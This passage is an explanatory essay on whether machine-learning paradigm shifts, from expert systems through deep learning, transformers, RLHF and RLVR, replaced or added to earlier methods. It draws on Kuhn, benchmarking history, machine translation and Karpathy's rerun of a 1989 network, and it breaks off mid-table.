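# Paradigm shifts in machine learning: do new approaches add to the old ones or replace them?

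## What counts as a paradigm in machine learning, and which changes are in dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. The programmer chooses a general form of model, a measure of error and a set of data, rather than writing out the steps as in ordinary software. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model until its errors are small. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on machine learning.

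The preferred approach to machine learning has changed several times since the 1980s. Researchers often call these changes paradigm shifts, a phrase from the history of science that suggests each new approach replaced the one before. But each approach may instead have mostly added to existing work, or replaced some parts and kept the rest. Deciding between these readings requires some technical vocabulary, a fairly exact definition of a paradigm, and a way to tell replacement from addition.

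### The technical terms

A neural network is a model that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a "weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Backpropagation is the algorithm that works backwards from the error at the output to find how much a small change in each weight would change that error. A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

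A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A graphical model represents uncertain quantities, such as a disease and its symptoms, as a network of probabilities. Both belong to statistical machine learning, which dominated from the 1990s to about 2012. These methods usually needed a person to pick out features, or measurable properties, beforehand. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of an MRI scan, which somebody had to turn into entries like "inflammation" before a learning program could use it. A deep network takes in the raw image and forms its own features, with edges and simple shapes in the first layers and whole objects in later ones.

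The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. Its central mechanism is attention, which estimates how relevant each word in a text is to every other word. Dhar gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". "It" refers to the road in the first sentence and the chicken in the second, and attention allows the model to connect the pronoun to the right noun. A large language model is a large neural network, now nearly always a transformer, that developers first train to predict text and then adapt to many tasks. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

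### Kuhn's account of scientific change

The talk of paradigms comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he applied the word to scientific achievements, such as Newton's *Principia*, that everyone in a field recognises and that researchers use for a time as models of what to ask and how to answer it. Such an achievement, called an exemplar, suggests further puzzles and ways of attacking them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. Kuhn also used "paradigm" more widely, for everything a community shares once it agrees on its exemplars, and critics complained that the word had too many meanings. The wide sense is the useful one for machine learning. In that sense, a paradigm is the approach a research community takes for granted: its model successes, its methods, and its sense of which problems and results count.

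Most research under a paradigm is what Kuhn called normal science. Researchers work on puzzles that they have good reason to think they can solve with the tools they have, and the solutions accumulate. When results don't fit the paradigm, scientists ignore these anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can. Kuhn thought they were right to do so, because researchers make little progress if they constantly question the foundations of their field. If enough serious anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. If a rival paradigm then takes over, the field has had a revolution.

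Kuhn defined revolutions as non-cumulative: an incompatible new paradigm replaces the older one "in whole or in part". One sign of this is that a field can lose the ability to solve problems it had solved before, which philosophers now call "Kuhn-loss". Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do by saying that all metals contained phlogiston, a supposed principle of combustibility. Lavoisier's chemistry abolished phlogiston and left the resemblance unexplained, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not hold such gaps against a theory. The problem later returned with quantum mechanics, which solved much of it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that a worthy successor must keep most of its predecessor's problem-solving power, especially where the problems are quantitative.

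The most disputed part of Kuhn's account is incommensurability, the thesis that successive paradigms have no common measure. It comes in several forms. The meanings of key terms may shift (Einstein's "mass" is not Newton's), observers with different training may see different things in the same experiment, and the two sides may disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve. This last, methodological form matters most for machine learning. When each side uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm, no neutral test can settle the dispute. Kuhn still thought paradigms could be compared, just as we can tell that a square's diagonal is longer than its side even though the two lengths have no common measure.

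Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who debated these questions with Kuhn, analysed science in terms of whole research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a programme as a hard core of claims that its adherents refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive while these revisions yield new predictions that come true and degenerating when they no longer do, though a degenerating programme can recover.

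### Model-types, and why Kuhn's terms fit imperfectly

Kuhn and Lakatos wrote about sciences that describe nature, whereas machine learning mostly builds things. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) introduced a term for machine learning, "model-type", which means a family of learning methods to which researchers commit themselves, such as neural networks, support vector machines or graphical models. Committed researchers not only use a model-type but also take its success on some problems as a sign that, with more work, it will succeed on many others.

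Researchers committed to a model-type pick problems on which it is weak, as deep learning researchers did with causal and logical reasoning, and try to fix the weakness. They seldom look for solutions outside the model-type. They also build what it needs, such as large data sets, specialised chips and software that carries out backpropagation automatically. All this looks like Kuhn's normal science. When a model fails, its supporters may blame a shortage of data or compute rather than the model-type, which looks a lot like Lakatos's protective belt.

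Dotan and Milli point out that model-types are not theories and do not consist of hypotheses. Support vector machines and neural networks are tools, so they do not make conflicting claims about the world. Dotan and Milli conclude only that philosophers should re-examine how much theory-making the old concepts require, but the distinction also affects whether new model-types must replace old ones. Kuhn thought new theories must displace old ones because a theory that resolves an anomaly has to predict something its predecessor did not. The two theories therefore conflict, and scientists cannot go on accepting both. This reasoning does not apply to tools. An engineer can use a convolutional network to turn pictures into features and a support vector machine to sort the pictures by those features, without any contradiction. The success of a new model-type therefore does not by itself show that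 it has replaced an old one, which can be established only by looking at what happened to the old one.

Methodological incommensurability applies to tools as well as theories, because people with different commitments can still disagree about how to measure success. The older vocabulary fits one area of research without adjustment: some neuroscientists use neural networks as models of the brain. These networks express hypotheses about nature, which most machine learning researchers do not intend their models to do. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) therefore analyses this work as a Lakatosian programme with a core and a belt.

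### The changes in dispute

In everyday use, the word "paradigm" is no longer tied to any of this. Dhar divides some sixty years of artificial intelligence into a handful of paradigms. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same word to a single technique, named less than two years earlier, for the last stage of training. Listing particular changes is safer than counting paradigms. The dates mark roughly when each change took hold, and the underlying ideas are often much older.

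- Late 1980s and 1990s: from hand-written rules to learning from data. Expert systems such as Mycin, an early program for diagnosing blood diseases, ran on if-then rules that engineers extracted from human specialists. The work could take years and the results were brittle. Learning programs found the relationships in records of past cases.
- 1990s to about 2012: statistical machine learning. Having turned to data, the field did not settle on one kind of learner. An analysis by MIT Technology Review of 16,625 abstracts of artificial intelligence papers found researchers trying support vector machines, Bayesian networks (a kind of graphical model) and evolutionary algorithms alongside neural networks.
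- 2012: deep learning. The usual marker is the victory of AlexNet, a convolutional network, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) counts 2013 as the first year of the shift, and adds that researchers had discussed deep networks for decades while mostly thinking them computationally impractical.
- 2017: the transformer, which improved machine translation first and then spread to text, speech and images generally.
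- From about 2018: pretraining with adaptation. Developers stopped training a fresh model for every task. They train one model to predict a very large body of data, which is the pretraining, and adapt it afterwards. Dhar treats this step as a paradigm in its own right and names GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as an example.
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of that year.
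- 2024: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Here the reward comes from an automatic check, for instance whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that work as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

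### Four kinds of change

Dhar's own summary shows why "paradigm shift" is too imprecise a term for this list. A table in that paper lists the successive paradigms, using a plus sign to mean "in addition to the previous case". The entries for sources of knowledge and for capabilities have plus signs from the second paradigm onwards. The entries for exemplars have none: first rules, then rules and networks, then deep neural networks, then pretrained ones. In the table, then, capabilities accumulate while exemplars are replaced. Cristianini holds in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* that a field has shifted when it replaces its exemplars, the success stories that define it, because its goals, methods and expectations change with them. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of this history but disagree about whether it was cumulative, because one is looking at capabilities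 and the other at exemplars.

In an addition, the earlier method keeps working inside the new system and developers put something on top of it, as when they fine-tune a pretrained model. In a component substitution, they exchange one part and keep the rest. Dotan and Milli mention a well-known example involving the simple mathematical function that a neural network applies between its layers. Researchers replaced the older S-shaped functions with one called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, but they kept the layers, weights and backpropagation.

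In a replacement, practitioners stop using the earlier method for the task, and its specialists' skills lose most of their value. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports a small example from the analysis of large text collections, where topic models built on transformers have displaced latent Dirichlet allocation, the former standard tool. That statistical method, introduced in 2003, infers topics from words that tend to occur together. A revival is the return of an approach that researchers had abandoned. Neural networks in computer vision are an example, at least by the account of three of their pioneers. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012.

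Three questions separate these cases.

| Kind of change | Does the old part still run inside the new system? | Do the old specialists' skills keep their value? | Do the problems and measures of success stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Component substitution | All except the exchanged part | Yes, except for specialists in that part | Usually |
| Replacement | No | Mostly not | Sometimes |
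| Revival | The abandoned part runs again | Skills that had lost value regain it | Often not |

The answer to the question about running parts depends on how finely one divides the system, though the question looks the most objective. If the pieces are small enough, some old piece will always turn up, if only matrix multiplication, and every change will count as an addition. Kuhn faced a similar argument in physics. Some philosophers argued that, because engineers still use Newton's equations successfully, Einstein had never overthrown them and had only shown where they apply. Kuhn replied that any theory, even phlogiston, can be defended this way by limiting its claims to the cases where it already worked. In machine learning, too, an old part should count as surviving only if it still does the job for which people valued it.

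Changes in which skills are useful appear more slowly than changes in which methods are used, but they are better evidence of replacement. A method can fall out of use while its specialists continue to do well, because much of what they know (probability, optimisation, how to run a fair experiment) carries over. Calling such a change a "replacement" overstates it.

The question about problems and measures can have a different answer from the other two. The newer topic models sort documents by theme, as latent Dirichlet allocation did, so that replacement left the goal unchanged, and Kuhn would hardly have called it a revolution. Pretrained models still used neural networks but greatly changed what people expected of them. Before pretrained models, a team that wanted to predict pneumonia trained a program on one hospital's cases and did not expect it to work even at the hospital nearby. With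 pretrained models, people came to expect competence at tasks for which nobody had trained the model. This question is also the hardest of the three to answer neutrally because, as Dotan and Milli argue, a rising model-type tends to come with its own measures of success.

### One change at several levels

Whether a change is a revolution also depends on the researcher's field. Kuhn's example was the discovery of X-rays. Astronomers could accept X-rays as a mere addition to knowledge because nothing in astronomy depended on their absence, but the discovery violated the paradigm that Röntgen and others who worked with cathode-ray tubes had been using.

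RLVR shows the same thing inside a single training method. In RLHF, developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a question, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, π, drifts from π₀, the model at the start of this stage, and β sets the penalty's strength. RLVR keeps the formula but replaces r(x, y) with v(x, y), which is a fixed reward if an automatic check finds the answer correct and zero otherwise.

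*Tulu 3* kept the existing learning rule and the transformer architecture. It used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm already familiar from RLHF, and still adjusted the weights by backpropagation. In the training objective, it replaced one component with another. The change in evaluation went deeper, because the standard for a good answer during training moved from what people prefer to what a program can verify. That standard is available only for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

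Descriptions of the whole training process differ too. The *Tulu 3* team ran RLVR after a stage of training on human preferences, so there it is an addition. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes a shorter process that goes straight from training on worked examples to RLVR, with no reward model, so RLVR replaces RLHF. Both descriptions are accurate. An engineer who specialises in transformers could see RLVR as an addition, much as the astronomers saw X-rays, while a colleague who builds reward models for mathematics would have to move to different work.

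## The case that machine learning advances by replacement

The claim that machine learning advances by replacement is about what research communities work on, how they judge results and whose knowledge they reward. It can be true even if some old techniques are still in use. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises.

1. Research follows exemplars. When a new exemplar appears, researchers begin to imitate it and stop imitating the old one.
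2. Standards of success change with the exemplar, and the older methods look worse under the new standards than they did under the old.
3. Knowledge of the older methods then loses value. Specialists retrain or lose influence, and few newcomers learn what they knew.

If all these premises are true, a field can abandon an approach before anyone has shown its limits, and the successor need not contain any of it. The argument depends on every premise. If a new exemplar appears but the standards stay the same, the change may just be a large improvement by those standards. If the standards change but the specialists' skills carry over, the same people keep doing much the same work on new problems.

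### New exemplars and old bottlenecks

Cristianini, whose 2014 article defines a paradigm shift by the replacement of exemplars, looked for one in the contents of the longest-running conference series in AI. That shift was the move to data-driven methods, so the Kuhnian reading of the field doesn't depend on deep learning. On this account, researchers seldom state their paradigm's assumptions and values outright. They pass them on through the success stories they tell, and newcomers learn from these which questions and answers the field respects. Conference papers are a good place to look for such stories, but they are poorer evidence about methods that engineers kept using without writing about them.

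Dhar's sequence of paradigms suggests that exemplars change because engineers run into bottlenecks, practical obstacles that more work of the usual kind fails to remove. These bottlenecks play the role that anomalies play in Kuhn's account of science. The bottleneck for expert systems was writing the rules, which often made sense individually but gave strange results when combined with many others. Learning from data avoided this problem but created another, the need to design features by hand, which deep networks largely removed.

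Dhar's example of the Cyc project fits the replacement view particularly well. Cyc set out to teach a machine common sense by writing it down, and the results disappointed its designers. Large language models later picked up a good deal of common sense as a by-product of predicting text. They did not build on Cyc's hand-written knowledge or need people skilled at writing it.

The new paradigms also had drawbacks. In an expert system, each piece of knowledge is a separate statement that a person can read, whereas a deep network spreads its knowledge over all its weights. Dhar concedes that deep learning is far better than its predecessors at perception but worse at explanation, which looks like a case of Kuhn-loss. But he also allows that an old paradigm may remain in use alongside a new one, as Newtonian physics does. His description of machine learning is broad enough to include if-then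 rules, provided that a program finds them in data. Rules therefore outlasted expert systems as a way of representing knowledge, but the new methods made the engineers who wrote them by hand redundant.

Deep learning took over computer vision within a few years, which should make the field an easy case for the replacement view. Kriegler (2022) applied Kuhn's phases to computer vision in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*. Kriegler found that researchers had been "eager to accept" the new models, but concluded that current deep learning methods cannot fully constitute a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. If that is right, a field can replace almost all its tools without acquiring a new paradigm, so evidence that researchers switched methods is not enough to establish a revolution.

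### How the standard of success changed

The premise about standards has better historical support. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson traced today's standard to a funder's decision. They interviewed 45 people from academia, industry and government, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

For most of the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave leading AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The researchers disagreed about what a good theory of intelligence would look like. John McCarthy wanted formal logic, Marvin Minsky wanted many interacting modules, and each thought the other's approach was wrong. They demonstrated their ideas on toy problems such as stacking virtual blocks. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the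 work, and judged it partly by how confident the speakers seemed at meetings.

Funding became scarce after interest in expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, had already proposed awarding grants by competition. Teams would transcribe recordings that their programs had not encountered before, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Modern benchmarking began this way. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a learning problem, a data set split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

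Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organised the first contest in 1987. One entry was a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University. The other, from BBN Technologies, was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical model won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and it won easily.

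Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists with theories of their own had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Faster computers and more digital data had since made them practical. But the contest also changed what counted as an achievement. It scored systems on word accuracy, a crude measure that ignored grammar, idiom and how much each word mattered to the sentence, so a linguist's theory now earned credit only if it raised the score.

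For about 25 years after that, researchers judged methods on more than accuracy. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Under the leading mathematical theories, simplicity or efficient computation also counted in a method's favor. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each popular for a time, partly because each had strengths besides accuracy. In the deep learning era, tables of accuracy scores largely replaced the learning curves.

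A dispute in 2017 shows how far apart the two sides had grown. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS for ten-year-old work on training support vector machines efficiently. They recalled how strictly the community had once enforced mathematical rigour, and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that preferring a method because it comes with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. They disagreed about how much a theoretical guarantee was worth compared with a better score, and neither side had to dispute any experimental result.

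*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint on the same history, describes a feedback loop. According to its abstract, benchmarks reward accuracy, and large deep learning models excel at it. But those models are opaque, which makes them hard to judge in other ways, so the field has to rely on benchmarks even more.

### Judging methods by the winner's conditions

Dotan and Milli reached a similar conclusion through a more philosophical argument. Suppose that method A is more accurate than method B when both have a thousand training examples, but B is more accurate when both have a million. Which method is better then depends on how much data the comparison allows. The same can happen with compute. Deep learning typically does best with plenty of both, while support vector machines and graphical models often do better on small data sets. Choosing to test every method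 on a million examples therefore favours deep learning.

Dotan and Milli's evidence is the reception of AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest. They point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, with far less effect, so a win alone doesn't explain why people changed their minds. They compare the case to early optics, where Newton's theory concentrated on refraction and Huygens's on interference. An experiment on refraction could decide between the two theories only for someone who already thought refraction was the more important problem.

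They argue that ImageNet stood out partly because of its size. The 2010 edition had 1,000 classes and about 1.46 million images, whereas PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 20 classes and fewer than 20,000 images that year. When the ImageNet database came out in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before managing to recognise one properly. After 2012 many researchers took the importance of large data sets for granted. The compute used for leading results also grew faster after 2012, doubling about every three and a half months instead of about every two years.

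Dotan and Milli add that such standards reflect social values. Tests that ignore how much data and compute a method needs favour large companies and encourage higher energy use and the collection of personal data. A community that cared more about privacy or energy use could reasonably rank the same methods differently.

The crossing curves show that testing on large datasets was a choice, but not that it was a bad one. Developers who have a million labelled images naturally want to know which method works best with that much data. The argument also implies that the older methods should keep their advantage where data are scarce. Koch and Peterson do report that millions of data scientists still use the older tools where deep learning is impractical or where they need something other than accuracy. The change of standards can therefore explain a replacement at the research frontier, but not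 in every workplace.

### Machine translation

Machine translation is the clearest case of replacement, because researchers rebuilt the whole system twice while the task stayed the same.

The first machine translation systems used bilingual dictionaries and hand-written rules. In a 1954 demonstration, Georgetown University and IBM translated Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of about 250 words and six rules. Progress after that was disappointing. In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies, and three years later he published a harsher attack on speech recognition. According to Koch and Peterson, Pierce's criticism left little interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986. Rule-based translation survived in commercial products such as Systran.

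Around 1990 researchers at IBM tried a statistical method like the one that had succeeded in speech recognition. Their program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, it searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of e occurring in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that f is its French translation. The program estimated both from text, so nobody had to write a grammar. In the early 2000s phrase-based systems improved on this by translating short sequences of words instead of single words. By 2007 Google had replaced Systran, which it had used for most languages, with its own statistical system. Hand-written grammars fell out of use, and most of the demand for people who could write them disappeared.

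By then the field also had a standard automatic score, BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the word sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in human translations of the same text.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained neural networks to read a whole English sentence and then write the French one word by word. The networks scored 34.8 on a standard test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. When the networks instead re-ranked the phrase-based system's suggestions, the combination scored 36.5, so for a short time the new method worked best as an addition to the old one. But in 2016 Google began to replace its phrase-based service with a neural one, which made about 60% fewer errors on average in human comparisons on simple sentences. The neural system didn't need the tables of phrase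 pairs, the separate models for word order or the skill of tuning these parts to work together.

Both changes displaced old methods and skills, but only the first brought a new standard of success. When statistics replaced rules, the field's idea of a good system changed from one that embodied a correct account of grammar to one that scored well on held-out text. When neural networks replaced phrase tables, they did so by scoring higher on BLEU, the measure phrase-based researchers already used, and they learned from the same kind of paired texts.

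### What happened to the experts

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025, revised October 2026), Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li measured the effect of deep learning on researchers' careers. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022.

For each year, they compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's papers with those of the researcher's earlier papers. A language model trained on scientific documents turned the texts into numbers that represent their meaning, and they used the similarity between the two sets as a persistence score from 0 to 100. Because short texts tend to look different from long ones, they drew equal-sized samples from the two sets 1,000 times and averaged the results. The typical score was about 41. They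 also scored impact from 0 to 100, based on how a researcher's papers ranked in citations among all papers at the same conference in the same year.

In simplified form, their main model was

impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × (1 after 2012, otherwise 0) + other factors

The other factors included the researcher's earlier record, the number and standing of co-authors, and fixed differences between people and between years. The estimate for β₁ was practically zero, so persistence made no difference to citations before deep learning. The estimate for β₂ was −0.177, so after 2012 ten more points of persistence went with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower. They also went with 0.28 more papers a year. The drop in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, which suggests that old expertise lost value gradually.

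Researchers who had published a lot adapted more slowly, as did those in large or long-standing teams. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence. Earlier citation success had a much weaker effect. Staying with familiar work kept the slow adapters' output high, so they were not necessarily being stubborn.

These results support only a weak version of the premise that old expertise loses value. A drop of 1.8 places in 100 is small. When the researchers matched 926 pairs of persistent and less persistent scientists with similar earlier records, the persistent ones had slightly lower impact, but the difference was not statistically significant. Falling interest in particular topics explained about a fifth of the main effect. Many researchers disappeared from the two conferences after 2012, but they tended to be junior people with few papers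 and citations, not established specialists.

The measure is also indirect, because it records whether people stayed close to their own earlier work, whatever that work was. A neural network specialist who kept working on them after 2012 counts as persistent, while a statistician who applied deep learning to a familiar problem counts as having moved. Researchers whose work was already close to deep learning before 2013 published more afterwards and had, if anything, slightly less need to change direction. A better test of replacement would follow specialists in an older method, such as support vector machines, and compare them with specialists in neural networks.

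Interviews give a better idea of how the pressure to change works. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described the same cycle. After an important paper appears, researchers apply its method to one task after another. This "exploit" phase produces well-cited papers that researchers themselves often regard as easy. When the obvious applications run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws, such as its biases or its need for large amounts of data, and to new designs. This "explore" phase eventually leads to another breakthrough, and the cycle begins again.

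Several interviewees thought the current cycle had narrowed the field more than earlier ones. One said that once a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned". Another described colleagues from linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning made them feel out of place. Some complained that reviewers with a stake in the current methods were hard on anything different. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* similarly complains that work without neural networks had become difficult to publish, and adds that many student courses ignored the older techniques. If students don't learn a method, its loss of value becomes hard to reverse.

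The interviews are evidence of how researchers experience these changes, but they can't show how common each experience is, because the interviewers spoke to only 26 people and chose them partly on one another's recommendation. The interviewees also used "paradigm shift" for changes much smaller than a Kuhnian revolution. These changes come every few years, and the interviewees disagreed about whether simply building larger pretrained models belonged to the exploit phase or the explore phase of the cycle.

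Koch and Peterson found that papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly flat. They treat the flat numbers as a decline because the whole field was growing exponentially. That is a reasonable description of the older methods' share of attention, but a steady number of papers each year also means that many people were still working on those methods.

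### Objections and replies

Kuhn's revolutions usually follow a crisis, but machine learning showed little sign of one before 2012. As Bao, Lu and Li note, mainstream machine learning researchers did not see deep learning coming. Several families of methods were competing on fairly equal terms, and researchers had no particular reason to think the field was in trouble.

Kuhn addressed cases like this in a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, where he wrote that crises are only the usual prelude to revolutions, and that a new instrument from one specialty can bring on a crisis in another. The graphics chips on which researchers trained AlexNet fit that description quite well, since they came from video games. Supporters of the replacement view can also point to the collapse of expert systems in the 1980s, which was clearly a crisis.

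The 1980s are hard to fit to Kuhn's pattern for a different reason. Koch and Peterson describe early AI as a set of rival schools that never agreed on a common paradigm. If they are right, benchmarking gave the field its first shared paradigm rather than overthrowing an earlier one. Neither episode fully matches Kuhn's pattern, then, and "revolution" may be the wrong word for both. This weakens the case for replacement less, since practitioners can stop using a method without going through a crisis first.

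A more serious objection is that the rival camps shared their benchmarks. Supporters of hand-designed features and supporters of neural networks entered the same ImageNet contest, and the losers accepted the result. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, which began to fade only when deep learning did remarkably well on a test that most of the field knew how to interpret. The test could hardly have changed people's minds if the two sides had had no common measure.

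Dotan and Milli would reply that researchers can share a test without agreeing on how much it matters. Researchers had to decide that ImageNet was more important than Schmidhuber's earlier victories. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of the field's reliance on leaderboards, adds that the choice of test set often matters more than the methods in determining which model wins.

The reply is stronger for the 1980s than for 2012. Accuracy on unseen data was not a neutral measure between linguists and statisticians, because it left out most of what the linguists were trying to achieve, and DARPA brought it in from outside. By 2012, however, researchers in statistical machine learning had judged one another's work by accuracy for two decades. Supporters of deep learning also did not design ImageNet to suit themselves, and nobody entered a deep network in the first two years of its competition.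 AlexNet won by a standard that competing researchers already accepted, although the emphasis on scale did grow enormously after its win, as Dotan and Milli say.

The remaining objection is that engineering methods, unlike rival theories, don't contradict one another, so the success of one is not a logical reason to abandon another.

Dotan and Milli accept the premise but deny that it matters much, since engineers can still disagree about how to measure success. Methods also compete for scarce resources such as researchers' time, places at conferences, and hardware. Gururaja and colleagues cite the concept of a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available machines. Their interviewees described something similar with software. Once most people use the same few programming libraries, a method that those libraries don't support takes much more work to try.

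This kind of competition can push a method out of use as thoroughly as a refutation would, but the outcome depends on conditions that may change. Neural networks had lost ground to support vector machines and Bayesian models by the early 2000s, largely because they were slow and hard to train on the computers of the time. Nobody had proved that they couldn't work, and they came back when suitable chips and large data sets became available.

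## The case that machine learning advances by accumulation

The comeback of neural networks can also support the opposite conclusion, because they won in 2012 with most of their parts unchanged. People who draw that conclusion think the central ideas of modern machine learning are decades old, and that progress since then has come from more data, more compute and many small repairs.

The accumulation view is a claim about methods, whereas the replacement view is mainly about research communities, so both can be right about the same event. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in both ways in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wrote that the network "evolved from" the multilayer networks of the 1980s and that it had set off "an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". The word "overdue" supports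 the accumulation view because it implies that the ideas had been ready for some time.

### Old ideas, more data and small repairs

In a commentary accompanying the reprint, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik counted three waves of interest in neural networks, beginning in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s. He judged that the third had the same main design features as the second. AlexNet contained some technical innovations, but Malik gave much of the credit to "big data" and "big computation". His judgement carries some weight because he had been a sceptic. Before 2012 he told Hinton that vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world data sets they used.

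In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, Hinton contrasted two explanations for why backpropagation had failed for so long. The popular one was that support vector machines were better because they took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. Hinton's own explanation was that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also chosen poor starting weights, which they could fix without changing the approach.

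Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that the early successes of deep networks relied on training one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to reconstruct its input from unlabelled data, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network to predict the labels. Once researchers found that the ReLU function made deep networks easy to train directly, they no longer needed the layer-by-layer stage to make training work. But pretraining on unlabelled data also helped networks perform better on new examples, so it became central to language models.

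Jack Morris extends the argument to the present in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers trained on text, RLHF and reasoning models. The mathematics behind them is older. Morris traces the error measure used in pretraining to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning used in the later stages to methods from 1992. He argues that each breakthrough instead introduced a source of data that nobody had used at scale before: ImageNet, the text of the web, human ratings and automatic checkers.

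Morris even doubts that the transformer was essential. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different design, a state-space model, in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as an early transformer trained on the same data. The result suggests that two well-tuned modern designs can learn about the same amount from the same data. It doesn't show that a design from the 1990s could have done so, or that anyone would have built the state-space model without the transformer as a target.

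### A 1989 network, run again in 2022

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tested the claim more directly in March 2022. He rebuilt a network described in 1989 by LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits from postal codes. As far as he knew, it was the earliest practical application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation.

The original network had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 adjustable parameters. It learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels, passing through the set 23 times. Training took three days on a workstation, compared with about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

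Karpathy could not reproduce the 1989 network exactly. The original data had apparently disappeared, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection, to the same size. The paper also left out how some of the layers connected, so he had to guess. His version still came close, misreading 4.09% of its test images (82 of 2,007), compared with 5.0% for the original.

Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the earlier changes each time.

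| Change | Test error afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the rebuilt 1989 network) | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy, the usual modern error measure for sorting into classes, in place of squared error | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a modern procedure for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| Data augmentation: shifting the images by up to one pixel, with 60 passes through the data | 2.19% |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and ReLU, with 80 passes | 1.59% |

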